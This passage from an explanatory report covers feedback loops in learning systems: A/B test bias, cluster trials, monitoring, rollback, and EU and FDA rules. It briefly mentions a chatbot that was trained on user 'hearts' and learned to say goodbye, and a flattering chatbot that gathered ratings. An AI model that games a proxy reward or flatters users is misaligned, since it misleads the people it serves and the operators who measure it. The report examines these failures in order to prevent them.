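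The last column comes from A/A tests, in which both groups get the same version. About 5% of these should show a significant difference by chance, but with separate data, 94% did. Two copies of a model that train on different users come to behave differently, and the usual margin of error ignores this because it treats every user as an independent observation. The difference in behavior is real, but it isn't evidence about which design is better. Tests with pooled data passed this check easily, since identical versions produce similar data and training on each other's data changes them little. An operator who checks a testing system only with A/A tests will miss symbiosis bias.

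Weighted training uses all the data but weights each record by how likely it is to have come from the version being trained. Suppose half of the users have the new version, and a separate model estimates that 80% of records for a certain kind of video come from them. Each record for that kind of video then gets a weight of 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 when the new version trains and 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 when the current one does. Weighted training removed most of the error, but its false-alarm rate was 45%, so it also needs wider margins of error than the standard formula gives.

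The weights came from a small network that guessed a record's source only slightly better than chance. Si takes this as a sign that rough estimates are enough, but Brennan and colleagues doubt that operators can easily estimate these probabilities in practice. Their doubt is reasonable, since Si's simulated videos had ten features and real recommenders can have billions.

### Randomising whole groups

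People can affect one another directly as well as through training data. If a job site helps half of the applicants in a town write better applications, the other half may get fewer interviews, which would make the tool look more useful than it would if everyone had it. A *cluster-randomised trial* therefore assigns everyone in a given town, clinic or country to the same version.

This works well if most of the influence stays inside each cluster. In the recommender example, customers got 80% of their useful data from their own town, and the error shrank from −3 to −0.6. The price is precision, because people in one cluster resemble each other. Statisticians divide the sample size by

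1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ,

where *m* is the number of people in each cluster and ρ measures how alike they are. With 50 patients per clinic and ρ = 0.05, the divisor is 3.45, so a trial of 10,000 patients is about as informative as an ordinary trial of 2,900.

Brennan and colleagues found signs of leakage between clusters in a test on a large working recommender. Countries making up 25% of the test received a new version that promoted recently published items. In untreated countries whose users had more tastes in common with those in the treated countries, people also began watching or reading more recent items, probably because the shared model had learned from the treated countries which new items people liked. The researchers acknowledge that this before-and-after comparison isn't rigorous proof, but it suggests that symbiosis bias occurs outside simulations and that even splitting a test by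 country doesn't completely prevent it.

### What a week cannot show

A week-long test mostly measures people's first reactions. Suppose an update raises each customer's use of a service by 2% but also raises the share who leave each month from 5% to 6%. After a week, total use is still almost 2% higher, so the test favours the update. The gain disappears before the end of the second month, and after a year total use is about 10% lower than without the update.

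The model may also have to retrain several times on responses to its own recommendations before its choices narrow noticeably. Some benefits also take time to appear, since a recommender that explores loses clicks immediately and uses what it has learned only later.

An early advantage can also fade. In Lee and colleagues' trial of exercise nudges, the lead of learned nudges over random ones shrank by about a third from the first month to the second, though chance may explain some of the decline.

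Operators sometimes use an early signal to predict a later result, but the signal can stop predicting that result once a system is trained on it. Hearts predicted that new users of Meta AI would return, but this stopped being true after Meta trained the chatbot to get hearts and it started saying goodbye.

An operator can measure the later result directly by keeping a comparison group, such as a random 1% of users, on the earlier version for, say, a year. The analysis must count everyone who was in each group at the start. If it includes only people who still use the service, an update that drives away dissatisfied users will seem to have made users happier.

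The operator must also decide how the older version should learn. If it stays frozen, it grows out of date and makes the new version look better than it is. If it trains on everyone's data, the new version influences what it learns. It can train on its own users alone, but 1% of users may supply too little data. No option is perfect, but for a large service I would expect separate training on a bigger group to be worthwhile.

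### Monitoring after release

Monitoring can reveal faults that appear only with time or at full scale. Jenkins, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *Continual updating and monitoring of clinical prediction models*, give the example of EuroSCORE, a risk score for heart surgery. Patients' outcomes improved so quickly that its predictions soon became outdated, but its successor did not appear until 13 years after the original.

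They suggest borrowing *prequential testing* from economic forecasting. The system makes a prediction, waits for the outcome, records the error and only then trains on the case. Suppose a model gives 1,000 patients an average emergency risk of 20%, which predicts 200 emergencies, but only 150 patients have one. Chance alone would typically move the total by only about 13, so a shortfall of 50 means something has changed.

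It's impossible to tell from the count whether the model was wrong or its alerts prevented emergencies. Jenkins and colleagues want monitoring results to feed back into the model, ideally with little delay. But if a score affects treatment, the hospital should find out why the results changed before updating the model.

Frequent updates also make testing harder. If a model changes after every case, each version can be tested on only one new case. Jenkins and colleagues therefore propose validating the update procedure instead of each version. An operator could run the procedure on several years of old records, month by month, and count how often it made the model worse. This would reveal an unstable procedure, but the old records contain only responses to what earlier versions did.

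### What to record

Diagnosing a loop months later depends on details that the operator has to save at the time. For the customer who asked about returning a lamp, a useful record might look like this:

| Record | Example | Later use |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Version 41, with a list of its training data | Finding every answer and label that a faulty version produced |
| Intervention | The full answer | Checking it against the returns policy |
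| Propensity | 0.8, with a shorter answer as the alternative | Estimating how a different policy would have done |
| What the customer saw | The answer, without a link to the policy | Judging whether she could have noticed the mistake |
| Response | A thumbs-up, then a complaint | Producing new labels under a different rule |
| Delay | 20 seconds, then two days | Separating first reactions from later ones |

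The operator should keep the original events as well as the labels, because a "success" label doesn't show that a complaint arrived after the record closed. If a user doesn't respond, the operator should record that too, along with how long the system waited. During an A/B test, the operator should also log which version each user had and whose data was used to train each version. Complete conversations can contain private information, so keeping these records can put users' privacy at risk.

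### Rolling back

Rolling back to an earlier version is the fastest way to stop a fault whose cause is still unknown, but it works only if the operator has kept the old weights and settings and knows which version was sound. When the update cycle is as short as Cursor's and a fault takes weeks to surface, many versions could have introduced it.

It helps to decide before release what would trigger a rollback. The shop might decide to restore the old chatbot if more than 3% of a daily sample of answers contradict the returns policy. Without such a rule, a team that sees ratings rising may keep putting off the rollback.

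After the operator restores the older weights, the log still contains data from the faulty version. If a flattering chatbot collected a million ratings in a week, the next version may learn the same flattery from them. The operator can use the version numbers to exclude those ratings or give them less weight. A rollback also doesn't undo a flight cancellation or correct a false belief that the chatbot gave someone. The older version may have its own problems, such as using a returns policy that the shop has since replaced.

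### The European Union's rule

Article 15(4) of the EU's AI Act, in the official text on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, covers feedback loops in high-risk systems that continue to learn after release. Developers must eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs influence the input for future operations, and must address any such loops with appropriate mitigation measures. The paragraph lists backup and fail-safe plans as possible ways to make a system robust. Article 15(5) calls for measures against manipulation of training data where appropriate.

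These requirements do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), it entered into force on 27 July 2026. Article 15 will now apply from:

- 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include certain systems for hiring, credit and policing;
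- 2 August 2028 for high-risk systems in the regulated products covered by Annex I, which include medical devices.

A system already on the market by the relevant date generally has to comply only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not the design changes. Ordinary spam filters and shop recommenders are usually not classed as high-risk.

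The rule clearly applies to a model that updates itself every night, but it is less clear whether a model that its maker retrains once a year "continues to learn". It also addresses biased outputs, so it may not cover an accurate hospital alert that spoils the next model's labels.

Technical standards could settle some of these questions. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, reports that only one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, had appeared and that the rest were still in development. Providers will also need a plan for monitoring their systems after release. The law firm Steptoe notes that the Commission must publish guidance with a template for these plans by 2 September 2027.

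### The FDA's change control plans

In the United States, the maker of a medical device generally needs new authorisation for a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, which would make frequent retraining impractical. A 2022 law therefore lets the FDA authorise a *predetermined change control plan*, which specifies future changes. If the maker follows the plan, it can make those changes without a new application.

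The FDA recommends that a plan describe the intended changes, include a protocol for developing and testing them, and assess their benefits and risks. The protocol should set the acceptance criteria beforehand. Suppose a plan allows a sepsis model to retrain every year if it detects at least 85% of cases and correctly clears at least 80% of patients without sepsis. A new version that reaches 88% and 78% fails, even though it detects more sepsis than required, and the maker can't release it under the plan. A maker that departs from the testing protocol will probably need to submit a new application.

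Plans can include automatic updates, although the FDA regards these as more complex and suggests limiting how much they may change the model. A plan should also state how often the model will be updated and whether every hospital will get the same version. If the model will adapt to individual hospitals, the plan should explain which local conditions justify the differences.

According to the FDA's page for the guidance, the current version is final and dates from August 2025. Its recommendations are not binding, but the law behind them is. The rules for newer systems are still developing. In August 2026 the FDA asked for comments on regulating medical devices that use generative AI, including how to monitor them after release. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that AI guidance is among the agency's priorities for the 2027 fiscal year. RAPS's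 *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs* describes a new document from an international regulators' forum to help other countries adopt predetermined change control plans (PCCPs).

A plan can fail to catch a harmful update if its tests use flawed labels. The sepsis model's maker could follow the FDA's advice and test each version at hospitals that supplied no training data. But if those hospitals already use the alert, their records will also leave out the cases it prevented, and a version that underestimates the risk of sepsis could pass.
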